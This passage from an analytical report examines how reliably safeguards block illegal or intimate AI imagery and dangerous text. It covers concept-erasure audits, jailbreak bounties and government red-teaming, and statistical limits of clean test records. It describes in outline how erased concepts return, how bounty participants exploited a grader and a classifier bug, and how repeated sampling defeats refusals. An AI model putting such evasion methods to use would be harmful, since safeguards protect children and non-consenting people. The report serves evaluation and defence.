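They then trained generators on filtered data and tested whether people could still obtain a legal stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Their measure is the number of queries $Q$ that gives an attacker a 95% chance of success. If one query succeeds with probability $r$, then $Q$ is the smallest $n$ for which $1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95$. They consider a model secure against a given attacker if

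$$t_1 + t_2\,Q \;\ge\; t_{\max}$$

where $t_1$ is the time needed to alter the model, $t_2$ the time needed to generate and check one picture, and $t_{\max}$ the time for which the defence should hold. They give 20 years as an example. This is close to a bounded-attacker guarantee, with effort measured in time.

Getting a picture of the stand-in from the filtered models took at most 12 queries. Each query takes seconds on a suitable processor, so filtering would delay a determined user by only minutes. Filtering did make human raters less confident that the pictures showed the stand-in, and the children in them looked at least six years older. As a side effect, one filtered model had difficulty drawing playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures in its training data had contained children and were removed.

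Creţu and colleagues also simulated a perfect filter by testing an image generator on a cartoon character that first appeared after the generator's training had ended. No prompt they tried produced the character. After further training on pictures of the character, the generator drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. They conclude that this kind of filtering offers "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models".

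This is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' work. Teaching a model one visual concept probably takes far less material than teaching it specialised scientific knowledge, and pictures of a popular character are easy to find.

Filtering training data more broadly can work better against prompting. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed all people from its training data and then couldn't get it to produce a picture of anyone, though an image-editing service could hardly use such a model.

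### Unlearning and erasure

A developer who finds a problem after training may try unlearning, which means changing the model so that certain training data no longer influences it. The reliable method is to retrain from scratch without that data, but this can be too expensive. Kale and colleagues note that cheaper methods give only probabilistic guarantees, and they argue that CSAM requires an exact one. But even exact unlearning guarantees only that the removed pictures have no influence. The model could still combine what it learned from the remaining pictures into forbidden content.

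Concept erasure alters an image generator to stop it from drawing a chosen thing, such as a dog or nudity. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways this could work. The model may lose the ability to draw a dog, or it may keep the ability and only steer away from dogs when someone asks for one.

To find out which, they tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. They first made plain requests for the erased concept and then searched automatically for inputs that would bring it back. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept for four of the methods, along with the same measure for unrelated concepts, where a high figure is good:

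| Erasure method | Erased concept, plain request | Erased concept, after the search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

A company that tested only plain requests would consider all four methods successful. The two that withstood the search did more damage to unrelated concepts. STEREO also did worse on another test, in which the erased model finished pictures that the original model had begun. The classifier recognised the erased concept in 21.2% of the finished pictures. This could matter for image-editing software, whose users routinely supply part of the picture.

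In the newest evidence, how often an erased concept returns depends on the kind of concept. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six erasure methods on 13 concepts by adjusting the erased model's internal signals during generation. Nudity returned in 48% to 77% of test pictures for the five methods they could audit, compared with at most 6% for random adjustments of the same size. Several objects also returned often. Monet's style never did, and most of the other styles and copyrighted characters returned much less often than nudity.

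These figures come from the better of two settings. They don't prove that the knowledge was still there, because Shi and colleagues took the adjustments from the original model and may have put back some of what the erasure had removed. Some of the pictures also contained only textures or parts of the concept. But the audit shows that a concept's absence from ordinary outputs is weak evidence that a model can't produce it. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) cites earlier work in which further training on a few samples revived erased concepts, and infers that current methods mainly disturb the link between words and pictures.

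### When users run the model themselves

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids the developer's account rules and monitoring, and can remove any filter that came with the model. Of the layers in the first table, only refusal training remains, along with any gaps the developer left in the model's abilities. The user can try to reverse both by retraining the model. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abusive material now comes from open-source models, as do most models adapted to produce CSAM.

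Users can also try as many times as they like on their own computers. Suppose refusal training alone stops 999 of every 1,000 forbidden requests, and a home computer takes five seconds per picture. A user would then need about 83 minutes on average to get a forbidden picture, and nobody else would notice the failed attempts. If the developer later releases a safer version, the user can keep the old one.

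A hosted model can have a milder form of the same problem if its provider sells customers the ability to retrain it, as OpenAI has done for one of its models. The problem is milder because the provider can inspect the training material and keep its filters around the retrained model.

Researchers have tried to build open models that lose their usefulness when someone retrains them for a harmful task. For CSAM, such a model would have to stay useful after training on either children's pictures or adult material, but not after training on both. Kale and colleagues describe this problem as largely unexplored. Many of the methods also require developers to train on the harmful task, which is generally illegal for CSAM.

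Websites that distribute models can refuse to host models adapted for abuse. Some block uploads whose hashes match those of known harmful models, though an ordinary hash identifies only exact copies. A company that builds its own hosted service on an open-weight model can put back every layer in the first table, but this doesn't affect the copies that other people run.

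## What has adversarial testing of real systems found?

The most detailed public record of people attacking a commercial system's safeguards concerns text about weapons, not images. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested safeguards Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from giving information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checked each request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. A language model generated training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

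### A bounty for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic ran the first test through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who find security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and about 183 of them actively participated. Anthropic told them how the system was built, and they attacked it by sending it messages. Everyone got the same ten forbidden questions. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions their jailbreak got the system to answer.

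To grade the reports, the team first had a model without safeguards answer the questions. An automated grader then checked how much of the same information appeared in the answers participants obtained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer, and a universal jailbreak had to succeed on all ten questions.

None of the 113 reports did. Nine answered more than six questions at the half-score threshold. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining all of their reports. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

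The result is impressive, but the prototype was not commercially viable. The team had set its classifiers to be so strict that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service.

The programme also exposed two weaknesses outside the classifiers. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but its author had benefited from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the output. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the automated grader, so Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the "successful" answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

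The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic's choice is defensible for weapons because someone without training needs many correct answers in a row. The team assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on its most successful participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process is about 0.6%.

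This reasoning doesn't apply to intimate images or CSAM, because a user needs only one forbidden picture to succeed. An image editor could therefore pass Anthropic's test for universal jailbreaks and still do badly at blocking these images.

### A version that customers could use

The team then trained smaller classifiers on a wider range of harmless examples, this time to block information about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks, including kinds absent from the training data, from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

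In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a Claude model protected by the new classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that shares the paper's title, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

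The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to find out by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated the accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the weakness. The grader also mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes.

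The two tests had different questions, participants and rules, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that the prototype withstood attack because it refused 44% of traffic, or that its milder successor was broken because it refused less. The tests do show that the deployable version offered no absolute guarantee, even for eight questions that Anthropic had chosen itself.

### The 2026 successor

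Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that, in further testing, red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for a system of the older design, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. Anthropic therefore replaced the separate checks with a classifier that judges the answer together with the request. To save money, the final version first screens every exchange with a check of the model's internal signals that needs very little computation, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more.

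The team compared four systems by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that obtained at least half-score answers to more than five of eight questions:

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the team's red-teaming | Real traffic refused | Classifier cost, older system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
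| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The saving in cost is large and easy to believe. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final version were exactly as vulnerable per query as the older design, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Compared with the third system, they would do so about half the time. (Both calculations treat queries as independent, which attackers' queries are not.)

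The results for the third system also depended on who attacked it. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A provider that relied on the bounty programme alone would have wrongly concluded that the system had no universal jailbreak.

At the final version's refusal rate, the hypothetical editing service would refuse about 5,000 of its 10 million daily requests, which most companies would readily accept. An image editor probably couldn't get the rate that low. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents for innocent reasons, but the editing service's ordinary business is altering photographs of people, including many taken on a beach.

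### How long government experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has attacked, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI is a state research body that tests leading models, often with the provider's help. It measures safeguards mainly by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model.

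On this measure, some safeguards have improved a great deal. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to the misuse of biology. Its experts got past the first system's safeguards in ten minutes because a publicly known jailbreak worked on it. The second system took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

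In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told an audience of researchers how uneven this progress is. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. Times also varied across the latest models from different providers, from roughly 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", which is fair, because the team gets better with practice and can reuse what it learned from the last system.

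The difference seems to come from money and attention. AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$, so ability accounts for less than a tenth of the variation). Safeguards for biology were better at providers that had built and tested extra ones. These results concern text, but they give a regulator good reason to ignore a provider's record on weapons when assessing its safeguards against intimate images. AISI also points out that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, in which case CSAM would be easier to block than intimate images of adults.

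AISI is a much stronger opponent than most of the people a provider has to worry about. It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could test the others. Someone without this access might need weeks to find what AISI finds in an afternoon, though they might instead wait for somebody else to publish a jailbreak.

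### Safeguards in the models of 2026

In 2026, AISI also tested the safeguards against cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours, it developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had identified for the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

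According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI acknowledges in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for the next model, GPT-5.6, that AISI again found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, and did so in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected more red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse 8.5%, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training of the model itself. The deployed system also has classifiers and account monitoring, and OpenAI can make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it flags as risky.

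This is progress, but an adaptive attacker won't choose requests from OpenAI's collection. OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated attacks. Retesting old jailbreaks matters because a retrained model can lose a defence that its predecessor had, but it doesn't measure how long a new jailbreak would take to find.

In July 2026, between these two launches, the AI security non-profit FAR.AI compared four leading models by attacking them under identical conditions (press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It started from more than 60 publicly documented methods and ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts against each model. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or cyberattacks.

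| Model | Random combinations that were universal, of 1,000 | Expert combinations that were universal, of 500 | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The last two costs are only what FAR.AI spent without finding anything. These results are close to the evidence needed for a guarantee against a bounded attacker, because they include the methods, the number of attempts and the budget.

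FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found one in every round of testing before that model family's launch. Both results can be correct, because FAR.AI deliberately used a basic set of known methods on a model that OpenAI had already repaired, whereas AISI invents new methods. FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. A provider could therefore mislead customers by advertising FAR.AI's result, even though the result is true.

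### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The published failure rates for Claude and GPT-6 Astra come from different tests, so they can't show whose safeguards are better. Claude with its 2025 classifiers failed on 4.4% of machine-generated attempts to get information about chemical weapons. GPT-6 Astra failed on 8.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, a rate that mainly reflects the model's own refusals. Each test would give a different rate on the other system.

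In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the measured failure rate depended heavily on the choice of attacks. With refusal training but no classifiers, Claude gave harmful answers to about 14% of a sample of prompts from the bounty programme and to 86% of the machine-generated jailbreaks. The safeguards were of the same type, though the model versions and grading rules differed somewhat. People wrote the bounty prompts to get past classifiers, and they had often changed the question so much that even a model without refusal training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. The team had removed prompts from the machine-generated set if they failed to get a harmful answer from such a model. A provider could therefore report a failure rate about six times lower by choosing different attacks, without making its model any safer.

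Failure rates also depend on whether a study counts attempts or models. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that about 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Roughly 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but every model was vulnerable, so the same data could be reported as a 3% or a 100% failure rate. If attempts are independent and each has a 3.4% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

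The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation, sent 134 models 627 requests that a terrorist might make, and 132 of the models gave at least some useful information. This result is not directly comparable with FAR.AI's, in which two of four models resisted, because a model seems to have failed Tech Against Terrorism's test if it gave useful advice even once, whereas FAR.AI counted only methods that unlocked most of a category. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, models gave usable answers to just under 2% of requests with one framing and 16.9% with another.

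Graders add errors of their own, and when failures are rare, those errors can be larger than the failure rate itself. The results also depend on the tester's access, since a tester who can switch off a safeguard is attacking a different system from the one customers use.

Comparisons are still possible within a single study. The four models in FAR.AI's study faced the same attacks on the same budget, so the gap between $58 and $14,200 is informative, at least about known methods. AISI's figures of ten minutes and seven hours also concern the same type of request. From these comparisons, a regulator can learn which system took more work to break, but not how often each fails among real users.

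### Grok, and safeguards that nobody had to defeat

These tests all measure how well safeguards resist people who try to get around them. In the largest known episode of AI-generated intimate images, most users apparently didn't need to get around safeguards. After Grok's editing feature arrived in late December 2025, people on X replied to photographs of women with ordinary requests to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

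Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had posted appeared in January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. An AI tool classified about 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies roughly 3 million such images. The group also identified 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The New York Times counted about 4.4 million images over nine days and conservatively estimated that 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

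Neither figure is a count of breaches of the EU ban. The campaign group included images of people in swimwear and underwear, which the ban may not cover, and didn't check which images showed a real person who had not consented. But if even one in a hundred of the 3 million images breached the ban, that would be about 2,700 breaches a day, compared with ten for the invented editing service.

On 9 January, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but left the capability in place. About five days later, it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

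Reuters reporters then tested the restrictions with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, although the reporters had often told it that the person pictured did not consent or would be humiliated. At the end of the month, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta declined the same or very similar requests.

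The Grok case is weak evidence of how well a good safeguard can resist a determined attacker, because it hardly tested such a safeguard. It is more useful for judging X's conduct. Competitors refused these requests, so safeguards that stop simple requests were clearly available. Seck and Maier argue that a company should assess the risk before introducing such a feature, as EU law requires of very large platforms, and that output on this scale makes it more than likely that X did not do so in good faith. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026.

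If a law requires adequate safeguards, it matters a great deal whether a safeguard was missing or was defeated. An inspector who gets a forbidden image on the first plain request has strong evidence against the provider. If she needs a specialist team and 30 hours, the same image is much weaker evidence, and Seck and Maier accept that no technical safeguard can fully prevent such material. A headline that reports only "the system produced an illegal image" omits the most important fact, which is how hard the image was to get.

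### Testing for images that nobody may make

The Reuters reporters could run their test because they used pictures of themselves and of colleagues who had agreed. A filter that can't check consent should treat a stranger's photograph the same way as theirs. Testers can therefore learn a lot about how filters handle non-consensual intimate material without making any, at least where the law allows intimate images of consenting adults.

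CSAM has no such substitute, since consent cannot make it lawful. In the United Kingdom and many other countries, a tester who gets a system to produce CSAM may have committed the offence of making it, and may commit a further offence by keeping the image as evidence. A red team's legal risk therefore rises the more often it succeeds. A bounty programme like Anthropic's would be out of the question, since it would pay members of the public to produce and submit illegal images.

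Providers can test safeguards without generating forbidden images, but each method is incomplete. They can send forbidden requests to the input classifier with the image generator switched off, which measures how many requests the classifier blocks but doesn't test the output classifier. They can also request images of a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did, but a safeguard may treat the stand-in differently from the real category. These limits are one reason there is no public record of testing CSAM safeguards comparable to the thousands of hours of attacks on weapons safeguards.

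In November 2025, the UK government proposed authorising organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models for CSAM before release, which would remove part of the legal barrier. The government also intended the scheme to cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, and planned to have experts design rules for keeping the material secure and protecting testers' wellbeing.

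Authorised testers could attack the whole system, including the output classifier, and report a measured result to the provider. The public would probably see only a summary, because the images must stay secret and a detailed account of a successful attack would help offenders. The proposal allowed testing but did not require it. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, objected and called for mandatory testing, since the providers with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to volunteer.

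## How much can a clean test record prove?

Suppose testers send 1,000 forbidden requests to the invented image-editing service and get no forbidden images. A service that lets through one forbidden request in a thousand would still have about a 37% chance of passing this test ($0.999^{1000}$). The clean record is therefore compatible with ten forbidden images a day, or even somewhat more.

### The rule of three

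Let $p$ be the probability that a forbidden request gets through. If $n$ tests are independent, the probability that none of them produces a forbidden image is $(1-p)^n$. This is tiny when $p$ is large, so a clean run is evidence against large values of $p$. By convention, statisticians reject every value for which a clean run would have had a probability below 5%. The largest value they can't reject is the 95% upper bound, which solves

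$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. The table applies it to the service's 10,000 forbidden requests a day:

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the share that gets through | Forbidden images still compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
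| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 11 million | 0.000027% | 1 a year |

Even a perfect score on 300 questions, the smallest sample that China's refusal test allows, would not rule out 100 forbidden images a day.

The 95% means that a tester who always uses the rule will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. The rule doesn't give the probability that this particular service is below its bound.

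A single failure in $n$ tests raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the company would need about 17 million tests to support a claim of one failure a year. It might prefer to fix the failure and restart the count, which is legitimate only if it leaves out all the earlier tests.

A company that already handles 10 million requests a day could plausibly run 11 million tests, but checking the results is harder. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each picture and works 2,000 hours a year would need about 15 years. An automated grader would be much faster, but the result would then depend on how many violations it misses.

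### What the rule takes for granted

The rule requires independent tests. A thousand tests made by rewording 20 requests 50 times each may provide much less information than 1,000 separate requests. In the extreme case, where all versions of a request succeed or fail together, the tester has only 20 independent results, and the upper bound is about 14% rather than 0.3%.

It also requires a grader that recognises every violation. If the grader catches only a share $q_1$ of them, $n$ apparently clean tests give an upper bound on the violation rate of about $3/(q_1 n)$. The weakest grader in Gao's study caught 16 of 270 violations. With that grader, 1,000 apparently clean tests would be compatible with about 500 forbidden images a day.

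A provider that retrains its model or changes a filter also can't simply carry the old test record over to the new version. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time without a failure caused by that repair.

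The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the tests come from the same mix of requests as real use. An adaptive attacker changes that mix on purpose. The jailbreak in the earlier example produced about 1,000 forbidden images a day, more than 30 times the upper bound that 1,000 clean tests would support. If none of the test requests used the jailbreak, running 11 million of them would not have helped either. (For this reason, evaluators also plot how much effort red teams need to succeed.)

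### Trying again

By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, a user with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. In general, about $3/p$ attempts give a 95% chance of success, which is the rule of three applied to the attacker. After $n$ clean tests, $p$ could still be $3/n$, and at that rate a user who makes $n$ attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean record therefore offers little assurance against a user who is as persistent as the tester was.

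The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every request works once in a thousand tries. It could also mean that one request in a thousand always works and the others never do, so repeating a failed request is pointless.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that for many requests the chance of a harmful answer is small but not zero. The researchers put 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

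Grader errors could inflate these figures. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false flag for 63% of the questions. Olmo's low figure suggests the grader raised false alarms far less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the grader is a possible source of error.

Ordinary rewording also changed the chance of a harmful answer. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance was about one in 8 million, but the worst of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack, raised it to 28%. A tester who tried only the original wording could have repeated it for months without learning this.

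Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied repeated jailbreak attempts. From 100 attempts per question, they predicted the share of questions on which an attacker would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. (The introduction gives 1.25.)

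They also found that an attack's success on the first attempt can be a poor guide to its success after many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A provider that tests each attack only once could therefore focus on the one that is less effective over repeated attempts. The predictions hold only for the chosen questions, attack, model and grader. They also treat attempts as independent, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

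### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A pass-or-fail test discards useful information. A request that would produce a forbidden answer once in 100 tries and a request that never would both usually count as one clean test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the difference between them to estimate what will happen when a model receives many more requests than its developer can test. Their main method has five steps:

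1. Draw a sample of requests, for example 1,000, from the mix expected in real use.
2. For each request, estimate the probability $p_i$ of a harmful answer. The direct way is to generate many answers and count the harmful ones.
3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which increases with $p_i$.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of requests that score above $\psi$.
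5. Extend the line to the point where $S = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of requests expected in real use. This gives a score of $-(\ln n + b)/a$ for the worst request, which converts back to a probability through $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line in step 4 approximately straight.

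Suppose the riskiest 1% of test requests each have at least a 0.06% chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1.1% chance. These chances correspond to scores of about −2.0 and −1.5, so the score rises by 0.5 each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Extending the line gives a 6.6% chance for the worst of 10,000 requests and 19% for the worst of 100,000. A test that drew one answer to each of 1,000 requests would probably have found no harmful answers.

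Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The team used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. To reduce computation, most experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without generating answers.

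The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. That share rose to 86% when the team forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. But some misses were very large, since the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer too confident. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

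In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the team had Claude 3.5 Haiku generate full answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error for the worst request fell to a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether at least one request would produce such an answer more than half the time.

This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a model with a clean record is likely to fail after release, but not to support a promise of one failure a year, because a tenfold error could mean ten failures. The forecast depends on only ten test requests, and Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most about a thousandfold. The invented service receives 3.65 million forbidden requests a year, so a forecast from 1,000 of them would require a 3,650-fold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues also assumed that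 requests in testing and in real use come from the same mix, and they studied attackers who do not adapt.

Testers can also estimate the rate of a rare failure in stages. If one request in ten produces a slightly bad answer, one in ten of those answers is worse, and one in ten of the worse answers counts as a failure, the failure rate is one in 1,000. Measuring each of these shares takes far fewer requests than measuring the final rate directly. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method on 12 models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, with as few as 200 tests for an estimate. They looked for excessively long or repetitive answers, which a program can easily score by degree. They drew their prompts from an artificial mix and warn that the results don't estimate how often failures occur in real use. They also report that OpenAI's simulation of real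 use becomes less informative as failures get rarer.

### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers flight-control software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, testers running one copy of the system would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

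Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one example, the trend in the data implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones are both harder to find and less valuable to fix. In a command-and-control system they examined, making the average time between failures 3.6 times longer required almost 12 times as much total testing. A provider that repairs jailbreaks as testers find them should expect progress to slow in a similar way.

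The image service's target is much easier to test. Flight-control software that reads its sensors ten times a second can be allowed to fail on only about one input in 360 trillion, whereas a service that promises at most one forbidden image a year can fail on one forbidden request in 3.65 million. The service's tests can also run on many computers at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates if a system receives few inputs and engineers can test it much faster than it operates. So the number of tests needed does not by itself make the company's claim impossible to support.

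The more serious obstacle is that the mix of requests in testing may differ from the mix in real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that in 1993 nobody could use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. Aircraft software has to cope with storms and tired pilots, but these are not deliberate attempts to make it fail. Some users of an image editor look for requests that defeat its safeguards, and they share the ones they find.

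As the example of the three layers showed, a company can't multiply the failure rates of safeguards it tested separately to get the failure rate of the whole system. Aircraft engineers had hoped to do something similar by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and having the programs vote on each answer. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proving that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving that the whole system is reliable, so testing the parts separately doesn't reduce the total testing needed.

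### What prior evidence can add

An inspector rarely judges a system on its test record alone. She may know that the provider has a good history, or that the system's design makes some failures unlikely. Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine such knowledge with test results. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the probability of getting through the next $t$ forbidden requests without a failure, after $t_0$ clean tests, is

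$$\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}$$

Here $b$ is the number of clean tests that the inspector's prior evidence is worth. If she starts with no relevant knowledge, $b$ is zero. In that case, after 1,000 clean tests, there is only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 forbidden requests will all fail, and the service receives that many in under two and a half hours. Even after 11 million clean tests, the chance of a full year without a forbidden image is only about 75%.

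If the inspector has 1,000 clean tests and wants at least an even chance of a clean year, she would need prior evidence equivalent to about 3.65 million more clean tests. Almost all of her confidence would then come from what she believed before the test, so those beliefs would need very good support.

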